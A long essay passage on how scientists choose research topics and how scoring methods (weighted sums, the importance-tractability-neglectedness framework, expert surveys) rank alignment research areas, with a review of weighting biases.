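A topic may be large because it is important. Li and colleagues had no objective measure of scientific value, so they couldn't separate a topic's importance from its size. Genes allow a better test, because surveys of the whole genome provide some evidence of which genes matter, regardless of how many papers have been written about each.

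In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues combined data on human genes from 36 sources and trained a model to predict the number of publications about a gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features. On genes held back from training, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. With just 15 of the features, the predictions were almost as good. These 15 include the length of the gene, the electric charge of its protein and how much of the protein cells make. Biologists already suspected that these three features made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Convenience probably doesn't explain everything, because some of the 15 features describe how well people or cells tolerate damage to the gene, which is also a sign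 of its importance.

Past research mattered as well. The 16% of genes that somebody had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When the model also used the number of publications about related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

Biologists favour important genes, but not in proportion to their importance. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in a genome-wide survey, yet they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones.

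Funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern. Stoeger and colleagues predicted the money spent on each gene from the gene's features and the history of research on its relatives, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 facts about links to diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Even the NIH's grants for exploratory and innovative research were as concentrated as the rest of the literature, in which 5% of genes account for half of the publications.

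The original obstacles to studying neglected genes have largely gone. About 27% of genes had never been the focus of a full publication, but for 83% of these, biologists already had data that could help them plan an experiment. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that at the current rate, it would take at least another five decades to study every gene properly.

A follow-up, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), found that scientists drop obscure genes when they write up their results. In 148 studies of gene activity, the experiments had picked out 18,295 genes, and obscure genes were as common among them as in the genome generally. The titles and abstracts named only 161 of the 18,295, and most of these were already well studied.

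Fear of being ignored no longer seems a good reason to avoid less-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues found that papers about these genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001. In large surveys of many genes, the choice of which to highlight made no clear difference to citations. These figures also leave out projects that were never published, but they suggest that the concentration on well-studied genes is partly habit. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor of whether authors highlighted a gene was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA for experiments) for it. They suspect that plasmid availability may simply reflect which genes many groups already work on.

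### What it costs to change topic

Funders can try to break such habits by paying scientists to work on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much funders would have to pay. In most NIH competitions, scientists propose their own topics, but the NIH also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for research on a particular topic.

The estimate depends on comparing the targeted competitions with the open ones. If changing topic had no drawbacks, scientists would enter whichever kind offered more until the extra rivals made the two equally attractive. If the targeted competitions remain more generous, the difference indicates how much scientists want in return for changing topic. Myers measured the size of each change with an algorithm that compares the text of a request with a scientist's earlier publications.

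Very few scientists responded. Of some 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request, about one in 1,800 led to an application. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the request had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered mattered much less.

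Getting a scientist to shift topic by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. Expected funding takes into account the chance of winning, so a grant twice as large and twice as likely to be won would be enough. Myers illustrates the distance with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away, which is about as far as the average applicant moves, would be to test a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV in monkeys. An outsider might not call that a change of topic. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost of moving one standard deviation at $1 million a year.

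Part of this cost comes from laboratory equipment, since single pieces often cost more than $100,000. The rest comes from specialised knowledge and from what people like doing. The estimate may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and scientists may have left those gaps because they found the topics unattractive. In that case, some of the premium compensates scientists for working on an unattractive topic rather than for moving away from their earlier work.

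Targeted grants may still be worthwhile, since Myers found that the scientists who pursue them may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. But funders may change the proposals more than the research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union and NIH programmes and finds that strategic funding clearly changed the projects that won money but had a more moderate effect on the publications that followed.

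### Which labs leave successors

A field can also become cautious without anyone choosing caution, if cautious labs train more of the next generation. O'Connor (2019) explored this possibility with a simulation in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*.

The model starts with 100 labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking, and no lab ever changes type. In each round, every lab attempts a project. Conservative labs succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit, which represents rewards such as citations, awards and status. Risk-taking labs succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20 units for a success, depending on the run. Each risk-taking lab has its own randomly drawn success rate, which for many is zero. After each round, an old lab closes. The lab with the most credit in a random sample then places a student, who opens a new lab of the same type.

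In O'Connor's model, selection often favoured risk-taking labs, even when they earned less credit on average than conservative labs. Most risk-takers did badly, but only the labs with the most credit place students, and those tend to be the few risk-takers whose projects keep succeeding. Tougher competition for jobs strengthened the effect, which casts some doubt on the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition makes science more cautious. But the model leaves out that young scientists often have to publish quickly to get a job, which might make them more cautious.

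In the model so far, students inherit their adviser's success rate. O'Connor points out that this is realistic for conservative work but often not for risky work. An economist who builds models of household bargaining can teach a student to build more of them, but Einstein's students couldn't expect to repeat his success.

In one of O'Connor's settings, where a risky success earns 7 units, the best possible risk-taking lab succeeds 18% of the time and earns about 1.26 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative lab. The average risk-taking lab earns only 0.36, and almost a third never succeed. If students inherit their lab's success rate, the best labs produce more labs like themselves and risk-taking tends to spread. If each student draws a new rate, most successors do worse than a conservative lab would, and conservative science tends to take over. Even with no inheritance at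 all, though, risk-takers won as often as conservative labs once a success earned about 10 units.

O'Connor cautions that the model shows how science could become conservative, not that this is what happened. But safe plans that an adviser can hand on are easy to find. In *Risky Business* (Musser 2026), the biologist Brandon Ogbunu recalls visiting graduate schools in 2003, when one prospective adviser proposed a plan for the next ten years of his life, which was to pick a virus family, work on it, and then pick a related one.

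### How far this carries over to alignment

Research on COVID-19 had a clear purpose and a deadline, but *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that scientists went on ignoring genes that genome-wide data had connected to the disease, unless those genes were already well studied before the pandemic. This early analysis couldn't establish how important each gene was, but it is a reason to doubt that urgency alone changes what people study. Alignment is younger and smaller than biomedicine, has fewer funders, and attracts many people who want to prevent a catastrophe, but that purpose may not keep them from drifting toward familiar topics.

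Public models and published tools are alignment researchers' equivalent of the plasmid catalogue, since they make some questions much easier to start on than others. A biologist can go on adding to the literature on a gene from 1991 because genes stay the same. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so alignment researchers regularly have to ask whether old results still apply. That may loosen old habits, though people can carry a favourite method from one model to the next.

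Myers's fourfold figure probably doesn't apply to alignment research. Much of this work needs computing power and access to models, which are easier to redirect than a laboratory built for one kind of experiment. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both changed their priorities without anyone having to change jobs or win a larger grant. NIH scientists could also ignore a targeted request and apply to an open competition, so the NIH had to make switching topics worthwhile. Where there are few funders, researchers have fewer ways to refuse, so a funder can redirect them more cheaply. It can also do more damage if it picks the wrong topic, because there may be nobody else to fund the one it dropped.

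The break-even calculation for jumps changes when failed attempts take less time. Suppose a jump succeeds half as often as a repeat but takes half the time. A researcher can attempt twice as many jumps as repeats in the same period, publish the same number of papers, and get 12.90 citations for each instead of 8.38. Ethan Perez's preference for experiments that take less than a day similarly reduces the time lost to failure. But the calculation counts only citations, so it can show that a risky project is good for someone's career, but not that the project is worth doing.

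O'Connor's model is the hardest to apply to alignment. The whole population of labs turns over about ten times in its 1,000 rounds, and alignment hasn't existed for nearly that long. But newcomers to alignment do learn what to work on from the people who train them, and some approaches are easier to teach than others. DeepMind's routine of proxy tasks and two-week limits can be explained in a blog post, but the research taste that Jack Lindsey's team relied on can't. If students can copy the routine more reliably, it could spread through the field for that reason alone, even if research taste leads to more important problems.

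## How does weighted scoring work, and what has it ranked first?

In 1772 Benjamin Franklin answered Joseph Priestley's request for advice on a difficult decision by describing his own method. He divided half a sheet of paper into two columns and spent three or four days noting reasons for and against. He then struck out reasons that balanced, sometimes two on one side against three on the other, until he could see which side was heavier. He thought such decisions were hard mainly because people never have all the reasons in mind at once. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a UK government manual that reprints the letter, calls the method perhaps the earliest example of the scoring that officials now use to compare policies and investment projects.

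### Adding scores

The modern version is a table in which every option gets a score on every criterion. Each criterion also has a weight, and an option's total is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … = Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the option's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. In the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which is also British, scores usually run from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1.

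Suppose a researcher gives importance a weight of 0.5, tractability 0.3 and neglectedness 0.2. A project that scores 80, 40 and 50 on these criteria gets 40 + 12 + 10 = 62. Another that scores 50, 90 and 60 gets 25 + 27 + 12 = 64 and ranks higher. If the researcher moves 0.1 of the weight from tractability to importance, the first project ranks higher, by 66 to 60.

A criterion's weight should reflect how much it matters to go from the worst option on the list to the best on that criterion. People tend to set weights by how important a criterion sounds, which the guide says is a mistake. If all the projects on a list are about equally important, importance should get a small weight in that comparison, however much it matters in general.

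Researchers can sometimes compare options without weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No positive weights can rank a dominated option first, so researchers can usually drop it.

Adding up scores also requires that the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third. A junior researcher with a good mentor might refuse to give up much importance for a quicker result, but the same researcher without a mentor might give up a lot. The guide advises people running such exercises to watch for the answer "it depends", because adding may then be wrong.

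### Why importance, tractability and neglectedness multiply

Easy progress on a problem that doesn't matter is worth nothing, but an additive score still gives points for the ease. A product doesn't have this fault:

V = v₁ × v₂ × v₃.

When scores are multiplied, a zero on any criterion makes the total zero. Uneven scores also give a lower total than balanced scores with the same sum. Ratings of 5 and 1 add up to the same number as ratings of 3 and 3, but their product is 5 instead of 9. Doubling every option's score on one criterion doesn't change the ranking, so to give that criterion more influence, you have to raise its scores to a power.

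For importance, tractability and neglectedness there is a more exact reason to multiply. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 while looking for causes worth funding, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to a reference entry called *ITN framework*. The best-known account is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and defines all three criteria as ratios:

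- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When you multiply these, the percentage solved and the percentage increase cancel, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar, which is the marginal return a funder wants to know. A researcher can replace the dollar with a year of work.

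For example, solving a problem completely might do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percentage point solved. If people now spend $10 million a year on it and doubling that would solve 5% of the problem, a 1% increase would solve roughly 0.05 percentage points. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it would do about 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good. If people already spent $100 million a year, the same $100,000 would be only a 0.1% increase and would do a tenth as much good.

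The last step assumes that a doubling still solves 5% of the problem when the budget is ten times larger. This is true if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling achieves as much as the one before. *ITN framework* describes the method as suited to diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones. The method can go badly wrong when each new person achieves more than the last, because the most neglected problem may then be the one where another person achieves least.

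Another criticism, from *Against neglectedness*, is that the middle terms cancel and so make no difference to the answer. One could equally well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. This is correct as algebra, and the breakdown is useful only if the three pieces are easier to estimate than the whole. They often are, since looking up total spending on a problem is easier than estimating the effect of one more dollar. Someone who can estimate that effect directly doesn't need the framework.

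The exact definitions prevent double counting. If tractability just means "it is easy to make progress here", raters will mark a crowded problem down twice, once because the easy work is done and again because the problem isn't neglected. Asking what doubling the resources would achieve separates the two. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records that the organisation adopted this definition to replace a looser, qualitative score.

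### What a rating from 1 to 5 leaves out

Most people who use the three criteria rate each one, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the ratings instead of estimating the ratios. The calculation looks like the formula above, but its result no longer measures good done per dollar.

Suppose problems A and B are equally important. A gets $1 million a year, and doubling that would solve 1% of the problem. B gets $100 million a year, and doubling that would solve 10%. The first extra million goes about ten times as far on A. A rater might reasonably score A 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for neglectedness, and score B 4, 3 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives 40 for A and 36 for B, so the two look nearly equal.

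80,000 Hours deals with this by using a logarithmic scale, on which every two points stand for a factor of ten. Problem A, which gets $1 million a year, scores 10 for neglectedness, and problem B, which gets $100 million, scores 6. Doubling the spending would solve 1% of A, which scores 4, and 10% of B, which scores 6. These scores have to be added, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If both problems score 12 for importance, A totals 26 and B totals 24, and the two-point gap correctly reflects that A is ten times better.

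Multiplying logarithmic scores can reverse the ranking. On a 1-to-5 scale where each point means a tenfold increase, an option rated 5 and 1 is ten times better than one rated 3 and 2, because logarithmic scores should be added, and the sums are 6 and 5. Multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which puts the worse option first.

A logarithmic scale keeps the meaning of the formula, but it doesn't make the estimates better. 80,000 Hours treats scores within three points of each other as close, and doesn't believe its own scores when they suggest that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another. It also warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health, for example, because it is an especially promising part of global health. Someone who wants a problem to score well can define it more narrowly.

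### Two sets of scores from researchers

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10, which he called "entirely subjective". None of the three best-known scorings of alignment research uses a logarithmic scale.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
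| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

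Helpfulness is how far an area's results would help prevent AI from causing a disaster comparable to human extinction, given that anybody can use them. Critch gave out-of-distribution robustness (making systems work in conditions they weren't trained for) a helpfulness score of only 1, partly because companies would mostly use it to release products sooner. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed, so an area with thousands of researchers can still score high if they haven't achieved much.

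Critch never combined the columns, so the table has no overall winner. Interpretability and accountability tie for the highest helpfulness score, while agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is, scores highest on educational value and 2020 neglect. Whether one of these three areas or computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, comes first depends on the weights given to those three measures. For every other area, at least one of these four scores at least as high on all three measures and higher on at least one.

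Two years later, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside scored twelve areas in the fifth post of their "Pragmatic AI Safety" series. They gave each area one to three dots on each of the three standard criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability. They had already limited the list to problems that suit experiments and that people can work on without making AI more capable in general.

Nine of the twelve areas got the full three dots for importance, so the ranking depends mostly on neglectedness and tractability. Three areas have three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability: keeping models from seeking more power than they need, making them honest, and getting them to weigh moral considerations. Using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks has two dots for importance and three for each of the other criteria. These four areas score higher than the other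 eight and tie with each other, whether you add the dots or multiply them. Hendrycks and Woodside gave no totals. They declined to put any single area first because they wanted the field to diversify.

Interpretability, which Hendrycks and Woodside call transparency, would come last if their scores were multiplied. They gave it three dots for importance but only one for each of the other criteria, because it had plenty of funding and had failed to meet its own goals. Critch also thought interpretability was very important, but gave it 6 out of 10 for neglect. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how neglect is defined. Hendrycks and Woodside counted resources, which makes a field with money and few results look crowded, but the same field would be neglected if you counted progress instead.

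### A survey of experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked many more people. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded. Each chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. Some rated far more than others, and together they made 546 assessments.

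They rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that an additional $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues numbered the answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), averaged them, and calculated

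promise = mean importance × mean tractability.

Neglectedness has no rating of its own and doesn't need one, because the tractability question is about what additional money would achieve. To answer it, a respondent should already allow for how much work others have done.

The five highest scores were as follows, with the number of people who gave each rating in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
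|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

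The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities models will gain as developers make them larger. The runner-up scores 0.08 higher on tractability but lower on importance, and no other area beats the winner on either criterion. In a ranking that added the two scores, the runner-up would come first only if a point of tractability counted more than four times as much as a point of importance. The choice of formula therefore has little effect on which area wins, but the scores come from three or four people.

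The ranking also depends on which criteria the survey left out. One respondent worried that research on forecasting abilities would help developers build more capable models, which could offset the safety benefit. Hendrycks and Woodside had named the study of general scaling laws as a possible example of this. The survey had no criterion for this harm, so respondents could account for it only by rating importance lower.

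O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Accountability, which tied for first on helpfulness in Critch's table, is therefore unranked. Evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research are also unranked.

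The published list of the 15 "most promising" areas doesn't quite follow its own rule, which required an average of at least 4 on both criteria. Two areas on the list fell short on tractability. Safety in interactions between several AI agents (ranked 11th) scored 3.86, and understanding how language models reason (12th) scored 3.5. Two other areas, communication between agents (16th) and pluralistic value alignment (19th), meet the cut-off but aren't on the list. Following the rule would also have given exactly 15 areas, but the list seems to be the top 15 by promise instead.

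The ranking also depends on how the answers are numbered. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered them from 0 to 4, the same responses would have moved understanding how language models reason from 12th to 14th. The shift is small, but a real measure of good done per dollar couldn't change because the answers were renumbered. Agreement is also a poor guide to how large an advance would be. An expert can strongly agree that $10 million would bring a significant advance in each of two areas, yet expect the advance in one to be ten times as large.

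### How the definitions favour evaluation

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Theoretical areas ranked much lower. Decision theory came 53rd of the 76 ranked areas, and embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. The bottom three areas all cover general theory about how neural networks learn.

The definition of tractability explains some of this. A team with $10 million can build tests for dangerous abilities within two years and show that it measures something nobody measured before. A theorist may need ten years, and may have nothing measurable to show after two. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage, and say they chose them to help funders make near-term decisions.

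The definition of promise lowers the rank of some areas that respondents considered important. Eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when it has reason not to, ties for 19th on importance but ranks 39th on promise. Practical security work drops further. Controlling access to a model's weights ties for third on importance but ranks 44th on promise, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

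But the time limit can't explain everything, because the importance question has no deadline and embedded agency still averaged only 3.55 on it, compared with 4.67 for monitoring agents. The threshold for severe harm may have mattered here, since preventing an accident that kills a few hundred people earns the same full credit as preventing human extinction, which is the main reason many theorists do this work. Respondents may also have thought that theory would help less. Critch, who was thinking about extinction, gave agent foundations only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness.

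The way the areas were divided probably helped evaluation too. Tests for biological or cyber risks are narrow problems with an obvious next step, which 80,000 Hours says tend to score well. The boundaries between areas can matter a lot. Within interpretability, checking whether the methods work ranked 13th and identifying features and circuits inside models ranked 60th. Respondents disagreed more about that second area than about almost any other, so its middling average ratings partly hide a split between very high and very low ratings.

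### The case for scoring

Despite these faults, scoring has advantages over a researcher's unexplained preference. *Multi-criteria analysis* stresses that scoring is open and explicit, so other people can challenge the criteria, the scores and the weights separately. Hendrycks and Woodside gave cooperative AI three dots for neglectedness, and a reader replied that Google Scholar listed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning for 2020 alone. The two sides could then discuss whether those papers counted, which would have been much harder if the claim had been only a general feeling that cooperative AI was good to work on.

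Scoring also forces people to compare options they would otherwise consider one at a time. A researcher who has always worked on interpretability has to compare it with cyberdefence on the same criterion, and 80,000 Hours finds that this can reveal large differences that intuition misses. The weights don't have to be precise. Edwards and Barron devised a rule for people who can only rank their criteria. With three criteria, it gives weights of about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. In their simulations, the rule found the best option 75% to 85% of the time, and the average loss when it failed was only 2%. Those results assume that the scores are accurate, which is a strong assumption for alignment research.

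In UK public spending decisions, officials may use this kind of scoring only to narrow down a long list, according to the Government Analysis Function. They must then compare the shortlisted options by estimating costs and benefits, or cost-effectiveness. A researcher could similarly use scores to cut thirty ideas to five, then examine each of the five carefully.

People can check written scores later. Critch predicted that interpretability's neglect score would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, which would mean that researchers had made most of the progress needed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, so the prediction looks optimistic, though 2030 is still more than three years away.

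## How do the scores themselves go wrong?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how people choose the ratings and weights in a weighted score. The numbers often depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which criterion people consider first. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reviews the evidence and the possible remedies. Some errors disappear once someone explains the logic, but most that affect weights persist despite explanation and training.

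In most of the experiments, students made hypothetical decisions about things like transport or housing. The results suggest which mistakes to look for in an alignment researcher's scores, but probably not how large those mistakes will be.

### Weights that ignore the range

A criterion's weight should depend on how much the listed options differ on it, but people tend to use the weight they think it deserves in general. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Their index is 0 if people leave their weights alone and 1 if they adjust them fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their average on this index was 0.34, with results from 0.17 to 0.75.

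The weights people give to criteria depend heavily on how they are asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared the range sensitivity of weights from three methods. According to Monat, rating importance directly scored only 0.12. Swing weighting, in which people imagine an option that is worst on everything and say which criterion they would most like to raise to its best level, scored 0.62. Asking how much of one criterion people would give up for another worked best, scoring 0.63 to 0.78.

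Monat illustrates the problem with a choice of three cars. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Cavalier costs $15,900, the Saturn $16,000 and the Accord $16,100, but the Accord is best on everything except price. If the buyer scores the best car on each criterion 10 and the worst 0, the Cavalier wins with 7 points and the Accord comes last with 3, because a $200 difference spans the whole price scale. With fully adjusted weights, price would get only 0.18 and the Accord would win easily. With Monat's weights for a buyer with an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, the Cavalier would still win by 5.1 points to 4.9.

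This also happens in practice. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 real uses of weighted scoring in environmental and energy planning. In a decision about wind farms, one participant gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a 117-million-euro difference in cost. The participant may have meant it, but was more likely thinking about acceptance and cost in general rather than about these specific amounts.

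An alignment team could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it gives importance most of the weight and shortlists three equally urgent AI control projects. If it then stretches the importance scores so that the best project gets 100 and the worst gets 0, a difference that nobody on the team would defend could decide the result.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise against asking people to divide 100 points among criteria by importance. They recommend stating the range of each criterion, using swing weighting, and checking some of the answers with trade-off questions. Monat would rather let people keep their general weights and change the scale. The chooser sets the ends of each scale in advance at the best and worst values they can imagine, so three cars with nearly the same price get nearly the same score.

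Raters may not treat a scale from 1 to 5 as one of Monat's fixed scales, even though it looks like one. In experiments on judging magnitudes, people tend to use most of a response scale even when the things they are rating are very similar. Someone rating ten interpretability projects for importance may therefore spread them from 1 to 5, even if all ten would get a 4 on a list that covered the whole field. Writing down an example of a 1 and a 5 before looking at the list should help.

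### How a losing option can change the winner

Stretched scales can also make a ranking depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a researcher compares projects A and B on importance, weighted 0.6, and on months until a first result, weighted 0.4. A scores 80 out of 100 for importance and takes 10 months. B scores 60 and takes 4 months. After the researcher stretches each scale so that the worse project gets 0 and the better one gets 100, A totals 60 points and B totals 40.

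A colleague then suggests project C, which takes 5 months but scores only 10 for importance. C comes last, with 33 points. But adding C lowers the bottom of the importance scale from 60 to 10, which raises B's stretched importance score from 0 to 71 and its total to 83. A's total is still 60, so B now wins, although neither project has changed.

The researcher could have prevented this by adjusting the weights. C made the range of importance 3.5 times wider, so the ratio of importance's weight to speed's should also be 3.5 times larger. With the new weights, 0.84 for importance and 0.16 for speed, A wins again, by 84 to 76. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that any ranking based on a weighted average depends on the choice of scoring scale if the weights stay the same.

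Multiplying fixed ratings avoids this problem as long as nobody revises the old ratings when a new option arrives. But people may well revise them. For example, a rater who comes across an unusually neglected topic may decide that the previous favourite deserved only a 4.

### How people divide up the criteria

*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examines how weights change when people see an objective in more detail. Splitting an objective into parts tends to increase its total weight, even though the parts add nothing to the original objective. Marttunen and colleagues report that every experiment on splitting found some difference in weights, and that people have shown the bias even after being told to avoid it.

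*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested whether training would reduce the bias in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the weight they gave a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it. The residents are probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour, because some students treated the task as a calculation exercise aimed at minimising the bias.

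Suppose an alignment rubric gives importance, tractability and neglectedness a third of the weight each. One project scores 90, 30 and 80 on them, and another scores 50, 90 and 40, so the first wins by 67 to 60. A committee then replaces tractability with three questions, perhaps thinking this only makes the form clearer. The questions are whether there is an obvious first experiment, whether the tools exist, and whether a result is likely within six months. If each answer gets the same score as tractability did and all five criteria get equal weight, tractability now makes up 60% of the total, and the second project wins by 72 to 52.

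Weighting the main criteria first and then dividing each criterion's weight among its parts would prevent this, but it can cause the opposite problem. Marttunen and colleagues looked at 103 sets of weights in which some main criteria had more parts than others. In 71% of them, the average weight per part was higher for the criterion with the fewest parts than for the one with the most. People seem to give the main criteria similar weights without considering how much each one contains. This doesn't prove the weights were wrong, because nobody knows what the participants truly preferred. But researchers should probably be suspicious if a criterion's weight depends mainly on how the form groups it.

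The usual advice is to describe all criteria in about the same detail and keep the list short. In three of the real cases, which had 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight least important criteria together weighed as much as the most important one.

Replacing a criterion with a proxy that is easier to measure can also distort its weight. In one experiment on pollution control, people gave more weight to the level of emissions than to the amount of illness, although emissions matter largely because they make people ill. By analogy, people scoring alignment projects may give more weight to whether a project will improve scores on a deception benchmark than to whether it will make models less deceptive. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise people to weight the underlying goal, then estimate separately how much the proxy contributes to it.

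### Starting points and equal weights

In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation of SMART, Swing, and best-worst*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) had 146 students in Tehran weight the criteria for choosing between a bus, a rapid bus, a taxi and the metro. Each student used several methods in random order. One of them, SMART, starts by giving the least important criterion 10 points and works up, while another, Swing, starts by giving the most important criterion 100 points and works down.

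When people give points to criteria to show how important each one is, they tend to stay near the number they start from. Someone who starts by giving the least important of four criteria 10 points and works up might give the others 20, 35 and 70, so the top criterion gets 52% of the weight. If the same person starts by giving the most important criterion 100 points and works down, they might give the others 80, 70 and 50, so the top criterion gets only 33%. The measured difference was smaller but in the same direction. Among the 84 students who named the same most and least important criteria under every method, the top criterion got an average of 42.5% of the weight working up and 36.7% working down.

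A third method, which Rezaei invented, compares every criterion with both the most and the least important one. It gave the top criterion a weight of 0.555. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this method is less biased because the two starting points bias the weights in opposite directions. They may be right, but nobody knows the students' true weights, so a wider spread isn't in itself evidence of accuracy.

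Trade-off questions have a similar weakness, though they respond best to changes of range. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about choosing an apartment. The weights depended on whether the questions compared the other criteria with the most important one or the least important one. Using both comparisons reduced the effect. A researcher can do something similar without special software by setting the weights twice, once against the most important criterion and once against the least important, and seeing whether the same project ranks first.

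People may also start by weighting all criteria equally and then adjust too little to reflect what they really think. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) modelled this in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) compared five weighting methods in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. They found that the bias toward equal weights was weaker in methods that compare criteria in pairs, and that arranging the criteria in a hierarchy reduced it in all five.

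Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of this drift in practice. In 96 sets of weights, the highest weight averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15. But these averages don't rule it out. Someone whose real priorities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but who writes down 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has moved a long way toward equal weights, even though the written weights are still far from equal.

Weights can also look equal because a group has averaged them. Suppose three alignment researchers each give a weight of 0.6 to a different criterion and 0.2 to the other two. The average is one third for each criterion, though none of them weights the criteria equally. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that such averages tend toward even weights and don't describe individual behaviour. A group should therefore rank the projects separately under each person's weights before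 averaging anything.

### Liking a project

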